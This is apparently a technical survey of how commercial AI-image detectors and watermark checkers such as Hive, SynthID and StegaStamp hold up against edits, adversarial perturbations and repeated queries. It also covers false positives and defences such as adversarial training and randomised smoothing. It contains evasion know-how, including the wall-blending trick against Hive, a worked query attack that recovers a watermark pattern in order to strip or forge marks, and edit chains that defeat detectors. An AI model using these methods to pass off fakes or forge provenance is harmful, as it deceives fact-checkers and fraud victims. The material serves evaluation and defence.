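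Of the changes tested, Glaze reduced Hive's accuracy the most. Artists apply Glaze to their work before posting it so that a generator trained on the picture cannot copy their style. It adds a faint change that makes the style look different to a model, and it was not designed to evade detectors. Hive flagged 3% of Glazed human works as AI but missed about a third of Glazed AI images. Ha and colleagues attribute this to training data. Few Glazed pictures exist online, and most are probably human art, because artists use the tool. A service trained on such pictures could treat the Glaze pattern as a sign of human work, much as some research detectors treated JPEG compression as a sign of a photograph.

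Illuminarty's detection rate for AI images held at 89% to 90% under Glaze, but this is weak evidence of robustness because the service also flagged two thirds of the untouched human art as AI. A detector that labels most pictures as AI will still catch most AI images after an attacker alters them.

Ha and colleagues also showed Glazed pictures to 13 professional artists with experience in spotting AI images. The artists missed 9% of the AI images and wrongly flagged 24% of the human works, while Hive missed 21% and wrongly flagged 4% on the same set. The artists' error rates were similar on pictures without Glaze. They looked for flaws such as impossible brushwork and mismatched details, which a faint pixel change does not alter.

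### The same service two months apart

After the paper was accepted, Ha and colleagues found a Reddit post that described how to evade Hive by blending a photograph of a white wall into an AI image. They tested this on 105 of their AI images, three for each combination of style and generator, blending in the wall at nine strengths from 10% to 90%. They ran the test in April 2024 and again in June.

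In April, 17.5% of the images passed as human-made with the wall at half strength or less. Most needed a strength of 60% to 80%, at which the wall dominates the picture. By June, the images generally needed a stronger blend, so Hive had become harder to fool. It had not improved at the faintest blend, where the reported pass rates of 2.91% in April and 3.85% in June correspond to three of 103 images and four of 104.

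The researchers did not know the reason, but they suggest that Hive had trained on altered images or otherwise updated its classifier. They also noticed that the number of generators Hive's website offered to identify had grown from nine to 27 by April. Someone uploading a picture in June could not have known that the page now used a different model.

Because of such updates, any published result can go out of date. An attack that worked in April may fail in June, and an update that adds new generators could weaken a defence against an old attack. Ha and colleagues also found that a small change in method could matter as much as two months of updates. In a June test on 63 images, blending the wall in with photo-editing software instead of their own script unexpectedly had a much stronger effect on Hive at the higher strengths they tried.

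### Ordinary edits

Guo and colleagues tested Hive and Illuminarty with 100 images from Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 100 photographs. They uploaded each image by hand, first unaltered and then with strong random noise. This required 400 uploads to each service, which would take at least four days under the daily limit. They had asked Hive about paid API access but received no answer.

| Service | AI images missed, unaltered | AI images missed, noise | Photographs flagged, unaltered | Photographs flagged, noise |
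|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hive | 0% | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Illuminarty | 20% | 86% | 20% | 0% |

Adding noise made both services more likely to label images as real. Illuminarty stopped flagging real images as AI-generated, but only because it labeled almost everything real. The noise was very easy to see, with a standard deviation of 0.2 on a 0-to-1 pixel scale, or about 51 of 255 levels. Two watermark detectors in the same test made no mistakes, with or without the noise.

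These figures help to interpret the Hive test by Mavali and colleagues, which did not include random noise of the same size for comparison. Hive still caught 89% of the AI art in the test by Ha and colleagues after noise of about 6 levels, and 77% of the photorealistic images here after noise of about 51 levels. It probably caught about a third of the Synthbuster images after a calculated perturbation of at most 8 levels. The images and dates differ, so the comparison is loose, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that most of the drop in detection came from how the perturbation was calculated, not from its size.

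Combining several edits can evade detectors much more effectively than noise alone. Succinct Labs' *Seeing Is No Longer Believing*, the largest test of commercial services, covers seven of them. The company publicly registered its hypothesis in February 2026 and has released the images, the detectors' outputs and its code. The benchmark, AdversIm, starts from 1,563 real images of the kind that matter in fraud cases, such as receipts, parcels on doorsteps and damaged cars, along with news photographs. Five current generators each produced a counterpart to every real image, either by editing it or from a description of it.

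Succinct Labs sent the images to each service's API and counted a score above 0.5 as a detection. The table gives the share of unaltered AI images that each service detected, overall and in two of the eight categories. For the receipts, the generators had to double every price on a real receipt, while the food pictures were entirely new.

| Service | All AI images | Edited receipts | Generated food pictures |
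|---|---|---|---|
| TruthScan | 95.3% | 99.8% | 96.3% |
| AI or Not | 93.8% | 73.6% | 100% |
| Resemble | 81.4% | 84.6% | 69.7% |
| Sightengine | 48.9% | 16.1% | 79.0% |
| Illuminarty | 40.7% | 20.5% | 79.1% |
| Reality Defender | 38.3% | 3.9% | 47.6% |
| Winston AI | 36.2% | 0.3% | 85.9% |

Four of the seven services missed more than half of the AI images before anyone tried to fool them. They did especially badly on receipts, where most of the picture comes from a real photograph. The result depends heavily on which service is used. For example, TruthScan would almost certainly catch a forged receipt that Winston AI would almost certainly miss.

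For the second stage, Succinct Labs kept only the images from Gemini and Grok, the two generators whose images the services had detected least often. It put each image through a sequence of edits: a rotation, a crop, blur, film grain, random noise, JPEG compression, and shrinking followed by enlarging. The sequence had a mild and a strong version and was the same for every image and every service. Succinct Labs calls the edits adversarial perturbations, but it did not use any detector to calculate them.

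The edits lowered the detection rates of the three best services, from 98% to 36% for TruthScan, from 90% to 11% for Resemble and from 90% to 13% for AI or Not. The starting rates differ from the overall ones in the table, so these figures must cover only some of the images. They probably describe the Grok images, because the paper reports that TruthScan remained usable on Gemini images even after the strong edits. Succinct Labs also combined the scores of all seven services by taking the highest, the lowest or the average, but the edits weakened all three methods.

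Because the test used the two hardest generators, its result is closer to a worst case than to an average. Succinct Labs edited only the AI images, so the test cannot show whether the services would have flagged genuine photographs after the same edits. The registered hypothesis was that, in every category, some combination of generator and edit would lower the average score on all seven services. It held in seven of the eight categories. It failed for damaged cars, where Reality Defender's scores rose slightly, although the service had caught only about 2% of those images before the edits.

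Succinct has a commercial interest in the outcome. According to its blog post *Seeing Is Not Believing*, the company is building infrastructure to prove that an image is real, as an alternative to detecting fakes, and the paper recommends cryptographic proof of an image's origin. The post also claims that simple edits "broke every one" of the seven services, which goes further than the paper, because TruthScan kept working on the Gemini images. Anyone can check the measurements using the released data, so the company's interest is a better reason to doubt its conclusion that detection is the wrong approach than to doubt the detection rates.

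### What the vendors report

AI or Not (2026), one of the services in AdversIm, later tested its own detector and announced in July that it had caught all 103 unaltered pictures from Meta's image generator and 100 of 102 that had been cropped or tampered with. In its press release, the company attributes this to training against manipulated images. Months earlier, Succinct Labs had measured a fall from 90% to 13% for the same service.

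Both results can be right, because the company's test used a different set of edits and only one generator, which was not in AdversIm. AI or Not may also have updated its model between the two tests. However, the company's test contained no genuine photographs, so a detector that labelled every picture "AI" would have scored 100% in both conditions. The press release presents a Reuters analysis from the same month as independent corroboration, but Reuters tested Meta's detector, not AI or Not's.

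NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested five detectors on 15 authentic photographs of verified origin, according to Webnews' Italian news report *Deepfake, i software anti-fake sbagliano ancora troppo*. It also tested them on photographs with light edits, such as a change of brightness or contrast.

| Service | Lightly edited photographs called AI-generated |
|---|---|
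| ScamAI | 93% |
| AI or Not | 87% |
| ZeroGPT | 80% |
| Hive | 27% |
| Sightengine | 27% |

Only Hive and Sightengine classified all 15 untouched photographs correctly. ScamAI got 40% of them wrong. AI or Not's 98% score on cropped AI pictures is much less impressive if it also flags most slightly retouched photographs. By contrast, Sightengine rarely flagged real photographs in any of these tests, but it missed about half of the AI images in AdversIm.

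The sample was tiny. The percentages fit a set of 15 edited photographs, in which 27% would be four pictures. Webnews also does not name the editing software NewsGuard used. If it was an AI image editor, the edited photographs contained generated pixels, and calling them AI-generated would be less clearly a mistake.

False alarms of this kind can do harm even without an attacker. Webnews reports that Hive rated an authentic video of the Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu in a café as 96.9% likely to be AI-generated. People then used that score to support false rumours that he had died.

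### Why the tests are hard to compare

Illuminarty took part in three of these tests, and its results look like those of three different detectors.

| Test | AI images flagged | Real images or human art wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Ha and colleagues, art | 95% | 67% |
| Guo and colleagues, photorealistic images | 80% | 20% |
| Succinct Labs, fraud and news images | 41% | 0% to 13%, depending on category |

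The company may have made its detector more cautious about flagging images. Illuminarty could also be more likely to flag art as AI-generated than edited photographs, or newer generators could leave fainter traces. Nobody outside the company can tell these explanations apart, because each team tested different images on a different date. Ha and colleagues' blending test is the only one here that sent the same kind of images to the same service twice, and the only one that detected a change in a service.

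Terms of service and costs restrict larger tests. Mavali and colleagues did not test on live social networks because of the platforms' terms, and they also note that a platform can change its image processing at any time, which would make results impossible to reproduce. Daily limits held Guo and colleagues to 200 images. Paid APIs remove those limits, but Succinct Labs, which used them, still edited images from only two of its five generators because of the cost.

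Researchers have run much larger tests on image-moderation services, which look for nudity or violence and do not check whether a picture is AI-generated. In *Old Tricks, New Models*, Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues (2026) sent about 600,000 queries to such services from OpenAI, Amazon and Google. They counted only the images that a service had judged unsafe before alteration, so a service would not look fragile just because it had missed many images from the start. On a sample of 1,000 images, inverting the colours changed the verdict to "safe" for 44% of those that Amazon's service had flagged, compared with 8% for OpenAI's and 6% for Google's. Turning the images grey changed at most about 4% of the verdicts on any of the three. A sample of 50 images would have shown the gap between Amazon and the others, but not the difference between OpenAI and Google.

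## Public watermark checkers and repeated queries

The commercial services in these tests look for traces that generation leaves by accident. A watermark checker looks for a signal that someone added on purpose, but an outsider can query it in the same way. Researchers studied what could be learned from a checker's answers long before AI images were common. Linnartz and van Dijk (1998), in *Analysis of the Sensitivity Attack against Electronic Watermarks in Images*, built on earlier work by Kalker, who had estimated a watermark by observing a detector. El Choubassi and Moulin, in *Joint Detection-Estimation Games for Sensitivity Analysis Attacks*, define a sensitivity analysis attack as one that estimates the watermark from many observations of the detector's output and then removes it.

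### A secret pattern and a sum

The simplest target is a correlation detector. The owner keeps a secret pattern w, which has one number for each pixel value, and adds a faint copy of it to the picture x. To check a picture, the detector multiplies each pixel value by the matching number in the pattern, adds up the products and compares the sum with a threshold τ:

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ ≥ τ means "detected".

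The positive and negative products mostly cancel in an unmarked picture, but in a marked one the watermark has shifted every value slightly in the direction of its pattern number, so the shifts add up.

Suppose a picture has six values and the threshold is 13. The owner marks it by adding four times the pattern.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret pattern | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | |
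| Original picture | 120 | 118 | 122 | 120 | 120 | 122 | 2 |
| Marked picture | 124 | 114 | 118 | 124 | 116 | 126 | 26 |
| Marked picture, half faded | 122 | 117 | 119 | 122 | 118 | 123 | 13 |

The attacker has only the marked picture and the checker's yes-or-no answers. Raising one value of the marked picture by one level changes the sum to 25 or 27, and the answer is "detected" either way. The attacker therefore first fades the picture towards a flat grey of 120 until the answer is about to change. Bisection finds this point in a few queries. Here it is the half-faded picture, whose sum is exactly 13.

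The attacker can now find one pattern number with each query, so six queries are enough to find all six. Raising the first value by one level brings the sum to 14 and the answer stays "detected", so the first number is +1. Raising the second value instead brings the sum to 12 and changes the answer to "not detected", so the second number is −1.

With the pattern, the attacker can go back to the unfaded marked picture and move each value three levels against the pattern. The sum falls from 26 to 8, and the checker no longer detects the mark. The attacker can also add two levels of the pattern to the unmarked original, which raises the sum from 2 to 14, so the checker reports a watermark that the owner never added.

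For an image with n values, this takes n queries plus the few needed to find the threshold. The number grows in proportion to the image's area, from 150,528 for an image of 224 by 224 pixels to about 3.1 million for one of 1,024 by 1,024. No choice of queries can recover the whole pattern in fewer than n, because a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit and a random pattern of n signs contains n bits. *New sensitivity analysis attack* (2005) proved that one of Kalker's algorithms converges and gave a new one that needs at most n + 1 queries.

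An attacker who only wants to remove the mark can stop earlier. If the threshold lies halfway between the sums for marked and unmarked pictures, the attacker only has to undo the mark in slightly more than half of the values. A checker that returned the sum itself would be even easier to attack. The attacker could raise three values by 1, 2 and 4 levels in a single query and learn all three signs, because each of the eight possible combinations of signs would change the sum by a different amount.

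Attacking a correlation detector with one fixed pattern can take hundreds of thousands of queries, but the attacker has to do it only once. After that, the attacker can remove the mark from any picture, or add it to one, without another query. Against a passive detector, the attacker has to start the search again for each new picture.

### Learned watermarks

Newer watermarks replace the fixed pattern with two neural networks trained together, an encoder that adds the mark and a decoder that detects it. The encoder can add a different pattern to every picture, which removes the main weakness of the correlation detector. Gowal and colleagues trained Google's SynthID-Image with a penalty that makes a mark unlikely to work when copied to another picture. What an attacker learns about one picture's mark should therefore be of little use on the next.

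A learned watermark's decoder is a neural network, so adversarial perturbations can fool it. In *Do Modern Post-Hoc Watermarking Methods Beat Broken-Arrows?*, Gesny and Giboulot (2026) also point out that these decoders have no secret key. Designers of older schemes could publish the method and keep only the key private. With a learned watermark, anyone who gets the decoder can easily erase marks or copy them.

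Gesny and Giboulot compared two learned watermarks, Videoseal and TrustMark, with Broken-Arrows, a 2008 scheme that hides a secret direction in an image's wavelet coefficients, which describe its coarse and fine detail. They marked 200 photographs of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels and adjusted all three marks to the same strength, a root-mean-square change of about 2 levels. Each detector's threshold allowed one false alarm in a million.

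One of Gesny and Giboulot's attackers could submit 2,000 queries per image and saw only a yes or no answer. This attacker could remove all of the marks from each scheme, but Broken-Arrows required a change more than five times as large as the learned watermarks did. This surprised Gesny and Giboulot, because their attack suits nearly linear detectors such as Broken-Arrows. They found that the attack's first unmarked version of a picture was much further from the original with Broken-Arrows than with Videoseal, and a search that starts from a poor point improves slowly. The gap was wider when the attacker had full access to the detector. Removing every mark then took a change of about 0.25 levels for Videoseal and about 2.5 for Broken-Arrows, even though the attacker also had the Broken-Arrows key.

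All three watermarks held up well against attackers with no access to the detector. Of the ordinary edits that Gesny and Giboulot tried, only JPEG compression at quality 5, which visibly ruins a picture, had an effect. Broken-Arrows did worse than Videoseal when an attacker accepted larger changes and passed the picture through the autoencoder of an image generator. The autoencoder discards some of the detail that carries the Broken-Arrows mark.

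The test favours the older scheme in two ways. It left out crops and rotations, which learned watermarks usually handle, and it used a different key for each picture, so an attacker could not reuse a pattern from one picture on another. It allowed 2,000 queries, while the classic attack would need 3.1 million at this image size, so an attacker who made more queries might do better against Broken-Arrows. Gesny and Giboulot did not test SynthID.

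### Google's SynthID Detector

On 7 October 2026, Google opened its watermark checker to everyone, after more than a year in which only selected journalists, researchers and media professionals could use it. *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026) describes it as a standalone platform for recognising content made with Google's AI or its partners' tools. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* lists the partners as OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, a South Korean technology company, with Apple to follow. According to IBTimes Australia's *Google Launches SynthID Detector Worldwide*, before the launch Google's Gemini chatbot and OpenAI's website each recognised only marks from their own company's tools. Mynavi News reports that Google has now marked more than 180 billion images and videos.

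A user of Google's SynthID Detector signs in, uploads an image, video or audio file, and gets a verdict. *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) describes the two verdicts available at launch. "Watermark detected" means that an AI model that uses SynthID probably made or edited the file. "Watermark not detected" means that the checker found no confident signal. The checker also marks the watermarked segments of video and audio files, but for an image it gives only the verdict. It cannot tell a fully generated picture from a photograph retouched with AI.

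Google's FAQ gives much the same reasons as OpenAI's for why a checker may find no watermark in an AI image. A forger can use a generator that does not add the watermark, so a negative result does almost nothing to rule out deliberate deception.

For pictures in general, a clean result is weak evidence that a picture is not AI-generated. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 pictures are AI-generated and half of those carry the watermark. A perfect checker flags 100 pictures, and the remaining 900 include 100 AI images. A clean result therefore lowers the chance that a picture is AI-generated only from 20% to 11%.

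The public checker gives an attacker only verdicts, and only a limited number per day. The version for media professionals also gives a confidence rating and a map of where in the picture it found the mark, according to Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation. Someone trying to remove a watermark could use both to see which changes were working. According to EBU Spotlight, published by the European Broadcasting Union, internet users have already made tools that they claim remove SynthID marks.

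### The attackers Google planned for

Gowal and colleagues describe the attacks they expected when only trusted testers could use the checker. An attacker may want to remove a mark, for instance to pass off an AI image as their own work. They may also want to forge one, so that an incriminating picture appears to come from someone else's generator. Attackers may prepare for either attack by trying to copy the model, extract its secret keys or alter the payload, a hidden message that can identify which company's generator made the image.

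What an attacker can do depends on their access. Someone with only the public checker can submit pictures within its limits, while someone with the full decoder can compute gradients. Gowal and colleagues single out an intermediate case, in which the attacker holds the same picture with and without its mark. SynthID adds its mark after the picture is finished, so subtracting one version from the other leaves exactly the change that the encoder made. Google can keep such pairs private when it marks its own images, but a partner company that runs the encoder on its pictures already has both versions. If Google released the encoder or decoder, anyone could obtain such pairs.

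The paper's goal is to make attacks by outsiders impractical at scale. It doesn't claim that SynthID could withstand an attacker with the full model. To that end, the team trained the decoder on edited pictures and tested it against stronger attackers than they expected to meet. They also considered storing a compact fingerprint of each generated image. An image would then count as genuine output only if it carried the right payload and matched a stored fingerprint, so a forger who copied a mark onto a photograph would fail. But storing fingerprints costs money, and false matches become more common as the collection grows.

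Google can update the decoder at any time, but it cannot change the marks in pictures already in circulation. If attackers found a weakness in those marks, it would remain in all of those pictures.

The paper's experiments measure how well marks survive 30 ordinary edits but include no attacks with repeated queries, so the number of queries needed to remove or forge a SynthID mark remains unknown outside Google. In *VOW*, Luan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used exact detector feedback, without the key, to assemble text that three different detectors accepted as watermarked.

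### Real photographs flagged as AI

A checker can also report a watermark that nobody added or forged. Full Fact had used the professional version almost daily for months to check pictures posted by British politicians. When the public version opened, Full Fact found five photographs that the tool described as "made or edited with Google AI", though the people who posted them insisted they were genuine. They included a candidate for the Welsh parliament with her supporters, an MP on a tram and another MP's guide dog. The professional version reported "high confidence" in one case and highlighted the trees in the background. In the picture of the dog, it highlighted an apparently random patch of grass.

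Full Fact calls these likely rather than certain false positives because it cannot rule out that software made a small AI edit, such as brightening the picture, without the owner's knowledge. It did not try to measure how often such errors happen.

Google replied that checking pictures without any prior suspicion makes an occasional false positive more likely, and a calculation supports this. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, a checker that finds every mark is wrong about one flag in eleven if 1% of the pictures carry a mark, but only about one in a thousand if half of them do. A fact-checker who scans everything politicians post is closer to the 1% case. The 0.1% rate is only an example because, as Rijo notes, Google's documents for the portal give no accuracy figures.

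Calculating a watermark's false alarm rate in advance can mislead, because the bits a decoder reads usually do not behave like fair coin flips, as Fernandez and colleagues showed. Gowal and colleagues cite this finding and instead measure the rate on large sets of pictures, as the makers of passive detectors do. As with those detectors, the measured rate may not hold for unusual photographs.

They also describe how a checker can abstain. For each upload, it calculates the share of unmarked test pictures that score at least as high and the share of marked ones that score as low or lower. It reports "detected" if the first share is tiny, "not detected" if the second is tiny, and no result if neither is. This lets the maker limit both false detections and missed watermarks, but leaves some uploads without an answer.

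On 15 October, a few days after Full Fact contacted Google, the company added an "Unsure" answer to the public tool, which then gave that answer for all five photographs. A spokesperson described it as a level for ambiguous or faint signals but did not explain how Google sets it. Full Fact later found that the updated tool still flagged a photograph from a care home, although the MP who had posted it said it involved no AI.

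Google told Full Fact that the threshold has to balance missed AI images against false alarms. Adding an "unsure" result also affects attackers. If Google created it by raising the score needed for "detected", forging a "detected" result is now harder, but an AI image can avoid that result by losing less of its watermark signal. Someone trying to remove a watermark can also learn from an "unsure" result that they have weakened it but not erased it.

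### Watermarks and passive detectors under the same edits

Watermark detectors clearly outperform passive ones on pictures that have had ordinary edits. Guo and colleagues measured this on 1,000 photographs and 1,000 images from Stable Diffusion. The best passive detector was DE-FAKE, which also uses a caption of the picture. The best watermark detector was a smoothed version of StegaStamp, which adds random noise to 100 copies of the picture, reads the watermark in each and uses the median result.

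After JPEG compression at quality 40, the smoothed StegaStamp was 100% accurate and DE-FAKE was 88% accurate. On edits not used to train any of the detectors, such as another compression format and slight warping, the watermark detectors were about 95% accurate and the passive ones about 85%, as long as the picture still looked similar to the original. The passive detectors did worse even though they had been trained on images from the same collection as the test set.

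At JPEG quality 20, the smoothed StegaStamp still had an accuracy of 99%, but Tree-Ring, which hides its mark in the random noise from which a generator starts, fell to 88%. Meta's Stable Signature, which adjusts the generator so that all of its images carry the mark, fell to 72%. The watermark detectors lost accuracy by missing AI images. Ordinary edits almost never made a photograph look watermarked, but they caused passive detectors both to miss AI images and to flag photographs as AI-generated.

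Guo and colleagues did not test crops or rotations, which make a large difference. Gowal and colleagues tested them on 10,000 photographs, with thresholds set for a false positive rate of 0.1%. The table gives the share of watermarked pictures still detected for three publicly available watermarks when the strength of each edit varied at random.

| Type of edit | StegaStamp | TrustMark-Q | VideoSeal 1.0 |
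|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Loss of quality | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Spatial changes | 25% | 41% | 68% |
| Several edits combined | 50% | 64–66% | 85% |

SynthID-O, the version of SynthID that Google offers to partners, caught more than 99.9% in each of these categories, and 98% under the strongest combined edits. Google ran this test on its own product, and Gesny and Giboulot's comparison did not include it.

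Guo and colleagues also attacked detectors with repeated queries, and the watermarks they tested resisted much better than those in Gesny and Giboulot's test. With up to 10,000 queries to each detector per image, Square Attack, which uses the detector's scores, made DE-FAKE miss more than 20% of AI images but hardly ever got a photograph flagged as watermarked. HopSkipJump, which needs only the detector's verdicts, could forge a watermark only by badly degrading the photograph.

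The watermarks probably explain much of this difference. Gesny and Giboulot set all their marks to the same faint strength, while StegaStamp's mark is easier to see. When Gowal and colleagues asked people to look for flaws in marked pictures, StegaStamp caused more visible flaws than any other method tested. Guo and colleagues used LPIPS, a computed measure, to conclude that the marks preserved image quality, but the ratings collected by Gowal's team show that such measures can miss flaws that people notice. A stronger mark takes more effort to remove, but users of an image generator may not accept it.

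With full access to the decoder, an attacker could remove every watermark by changing pixel values by at most 2.6 levels, and forge one on every photograph with changes of at most 1.3 levels. DE-FAKE failed completely in both directions at about 0.8 levels. Forging a StegaStamp mark requires changing more bits than removing one, yet it took a smaller change to the picture. The difficulty of forging a mark through queries therefore comes largely from not having the decoder. Gowal and colleagues expect forgery to become the more important threat once a company releases its decoder, because removal is then easy.

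## Making the detector's verdict harder to change

The maker of a passive detector does not control the traces a generator leaves, whereas the designer of a watermark can make it stronger and so harder to remove. The detector's maker can only change how the detector reads those traces or what the service does to an upload before scoring it. Most defences researchers have tried come from work on object classifiers, and they work less well on evidence this faint.

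### Training on attacked images

Ordinary training adjusts a detector's parameters θ to make its loss L small. The loss is a number that grows as the score moves away from the right answer y. Adversarial training instead minimises the loss on the worst version of each image that the perturbation budget allows:

min over θ of the average of [ max over |δ| ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

The maximum inside the brackets is a white-box attack. For each training image x, the software takes several gradient steps to find the perturbation δ that raises the loss most. It then adjusts θ to lower the loss on the perturbed image, and this step corresponds to the minimum outside the brackets. The adjusted detector has different weak points, so the software must compute new attacks for the next batch. With ten gradient steps per attack, training takes about eleven times as much computation as ordinary training.

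Changing every pixel value by one level moved the invented linear detector's z by up to 2.95, so its verdict is safe from that change only if z is above 2.95 for an AI image or below −2.95 for a photograph. Making all the weights larger doesn't help, because the 2.95 grows by the same factor. The detector has to shift its weight to pixel values that differ a lot between AI and real pictures. A value is worth using only if its averages in the two groups differ by more than twice the maximum change allowed, since the attacker can shift AI images one way and photographs the other. At 8/255, that means more than 16 levels. Visible objects can easily differ by that much, but the traces of a generator may amount to a level or two. Deep networks are not linear, so this rule is only a rough guide to why detectors might do badly here.

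Zhang and colleagues applied three kinds of adversarial training to four detectors, each on two collections of images. In 22 of the 24 combinations, accuracy on unaltered images fell below 70%. The table gives results for two detectors on images from ProGAN. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that balances accuracy on unaltered images against stability under attack. PGD is the standard white-box attack, which alters an image in small gradient steps.

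| Detector | Training | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNNSpot | Ordinary | 99.9% | 0% | 0.2% |
| CNNSpot | Adversarial | 50.6% | 49.9% | 45.4% |
| CNNSpot | TRADES | 50.1% | 6.5% | 50.1% |
| UnivFD | Ordinary | 98.8% | 0% | 0.04% |
| UnivFD | Adversarial | 69.6% | 0% | 0.5% |
| UnivFD | TRADES | 95.5% | 0% | 0.4% |

A detector that gives every picture the same answer is right half the time, attacked or not, so the 49.9% in the second row doesn't show robustness. UnivFD kept its accuracy with TRADES training but was no harder to fool, even for an attacker who had only its scores.

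The same type of network did not collapse when Zhang and colleagues trained it adversarially to tell dogs from cats. When they trained it to detect AI images, its internal features held almost no information about the correct label throughout training. *Vulnerabilities in AI Generated Image Detection* offers another explanation, that detectors learn superficial artefacts early in training and lose them as soon as the attacks start. That paper shares authors with Zhang's and reports the same accuracy figures, so it does not confirm them independently.

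Jiang and colleagues do provide separate evidence, from two detectors that classify reconstruction errors. They trained each one adversarially on images from four generators.

| Generator | DIRE, unaltered | DIRE, attacked | LaRE², unaltered | LaRE², attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADM | 64.4% | 0.0% | 74.0% | 23.1% |
| Flux | 85.6% | 0.0% | 98.1% | 90.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 77.4% | 0.0% | 76.0% | 27.9% |
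| VQDM | 76.4% | 3.4% | 75.5% | 38.5% |

LaRE² on Flux images is the exception, showing that adversarial training can work on some AI images. Jiang and colleagues found that perturbations changed LaRE²'s error signal least on Flux, relative to the signal's size, and that adversarial training reduced the change further. When the perturbation nearly drowns out the signal, as it does for DIRE, the detector has no usable signal to learn from during training.

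A company could use less computation by collecting some attacked images once and adding them to its training data. The detector would learn to recognise those perturbations, but the attacker can compute new ones against the updated model. Adversarial training repeats the attack at every step for this reason. Training on ordinary edits, such as blurring and compression, also gives limited protection. In *Vulnerabilities in AI Generated Image Detection*, raising the chance of blurring and compressing each training image from 10% to 50% reduced the success rate of PGD against a Swin transformer from 99.3% to 87.3%, but reduced that of the paper's own attack, FPBA, only from 100% to 99.2%.

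### Starting from a robust image model

A detector built on CLIP can inherit some robustness without adversarial training of its own. RobustCLIP is a version of CLIP fine-tuned so that its features change little when the image is perturbed. Mavali and colleagues put it in place of the ordinary CLIP inside UnivFD and trained only the last linear layer, on the same images as before. They made two versions, R2 and R4, from copies of RobustCLIP fine-tuned at budgets of 2/255 and 4/255, and attacked both at 8/255. The table gives the AUROC.

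| Attack | UnivFD | R2 | R4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.914 | 0.883 | 0.844 |
| Three substitutes | 0.000 | 0.758 | 0.781 |
| Three substitutes, varied inputs | 0.001 | 0.605 | 0.722 |
| One pattern for all images | 0.286 | 0.773 | 0.781 |
| 500 score queries | 0.662 | 0.765 | 0.782 |

The paper's text gives 0.689 and 0.757 for the attack with varied inputs, which are higher than the figures in its table. According to the table, R4's AUROC is 0.07 lower than the original's on unaltered images, but it is still 0.722 under an attack that made the original useless. The results at a 5% false positive rate are less encouraging. R4 catches 54.4% of unaltered AI images, compared with 65.9% for the original, and R4's share falls to 29.7% under the strongest attack.

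Mavali and colleagues tested the defended models with the same attacks as before and report no attack that used those models' own gradients. The perturbations computed on substitute models exploit weaknesses of ordinary CLIP and of convolutional networks, and RobustCLIP may have different weaknesses. The query attack did adapt to the defended detector's outputs, but it had also been the weakest attack on the original detector.

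Zhang and colleagues attacked the same kind of detector with full access to the model and a budget of 8/255. Accuracy on ProGAN images fell from 81.0% to 3.4% under PGD and to about 2% under AutoAttack. On GenImage, it fell from 79.8% to about 11% and 8% respectively. Another white-box attack, C&W, left accuracy at 75% to 77%. The defence therefore fails against someone who has the model. We cannot tell from these figures which budget is better, because the two versions of the detector have exactly the same accuracy on unaltered images, which is odd for two different image models.

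A detector built on RobustCLIP may also fail against a better-informed outsider. Two research groups have built such detectors, so an attacker who suspects that a service uses RobustCLIP could train a substitute detector on the same model. In tests by Mamede and colleagues, attacks transferred better between detectors that shared a pretrained model. Neither Mavali's group nor Zhang's tried this attack on RobustCLIP.

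### A vote over noisy copies

Random noise usually moves a detector's score much less than a calculated perturbation of the same size. Randomised smoothing takes advantage of this by running the detector on many copies of the upload, each with different random noise added, and returning the majority verdict.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no perturbation smaller than a certain radius R can change that majority verdict:

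R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p_A is the chance that a noisy copy gets the winning verdict, and p_B is the chance that it gets the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. If σ = 0.25 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale and 90% of the copies come back as "AI",

R = 0.125 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.32.

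A perturbation shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. The worst case is a flat detector boundary perpendicular to the shift. If 90% of the copies are on the "AI" side, the centre of the cloud is 1.28 standard deviations from that boundary. With a noise standard deviation of 0.25, the attacker has to shift the cloud by 1.28 × 0.25 = 0.32 to bring the vote to a tie. Any other boundary shape requires at least as large a shift. The proof assumes nothing about how the detector works, so it holds for any network and against attacks not yet invented.

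R limits the overall size of the perturbation, not the change to any single value. A perturbation of size 0.32 can change about 6,700 of the 150,528 values by one level each. A radius of 0.32 would have stopped the 2020 attack that got 89.7% of AI images past Wang's detector, because changing 4% of the pixels by one level produces a perturbation of size at most 0.30. But changing every value by one level produces a size of 1.52, and changing every value by 8 levels produces a size of 12.2, about 38 times the radius.

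A more decisive vote helps only a little. The service can estimate p_A only by sampling, and Cohen and colleagues calculate that certifying a radius of 4σ with 99.9% confidence takes about 100,000 noisy copies, all with the same verdict. With σ = 0.25, that radius is 1.0, which is smaller than a one-level change to every pixel value. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took them 110 seconds. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) also describes smoothing as needing tens or hundreds of thousands of noisy samples for each input. *LipNeXt* (2026) adds that a small chance of a wrong certificate, typically kept below 0.1%, makes the method unsuitable where a guarantee has to be absolute.

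A service that wants only the majority verdict, without a certificate, can use far fewer copies. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds per image, but the vote was too close to give a verdict for 12% of the images. An attacker can also aim for a close vote to force the service to decline to answer.

### Whether the noise erases the evidence

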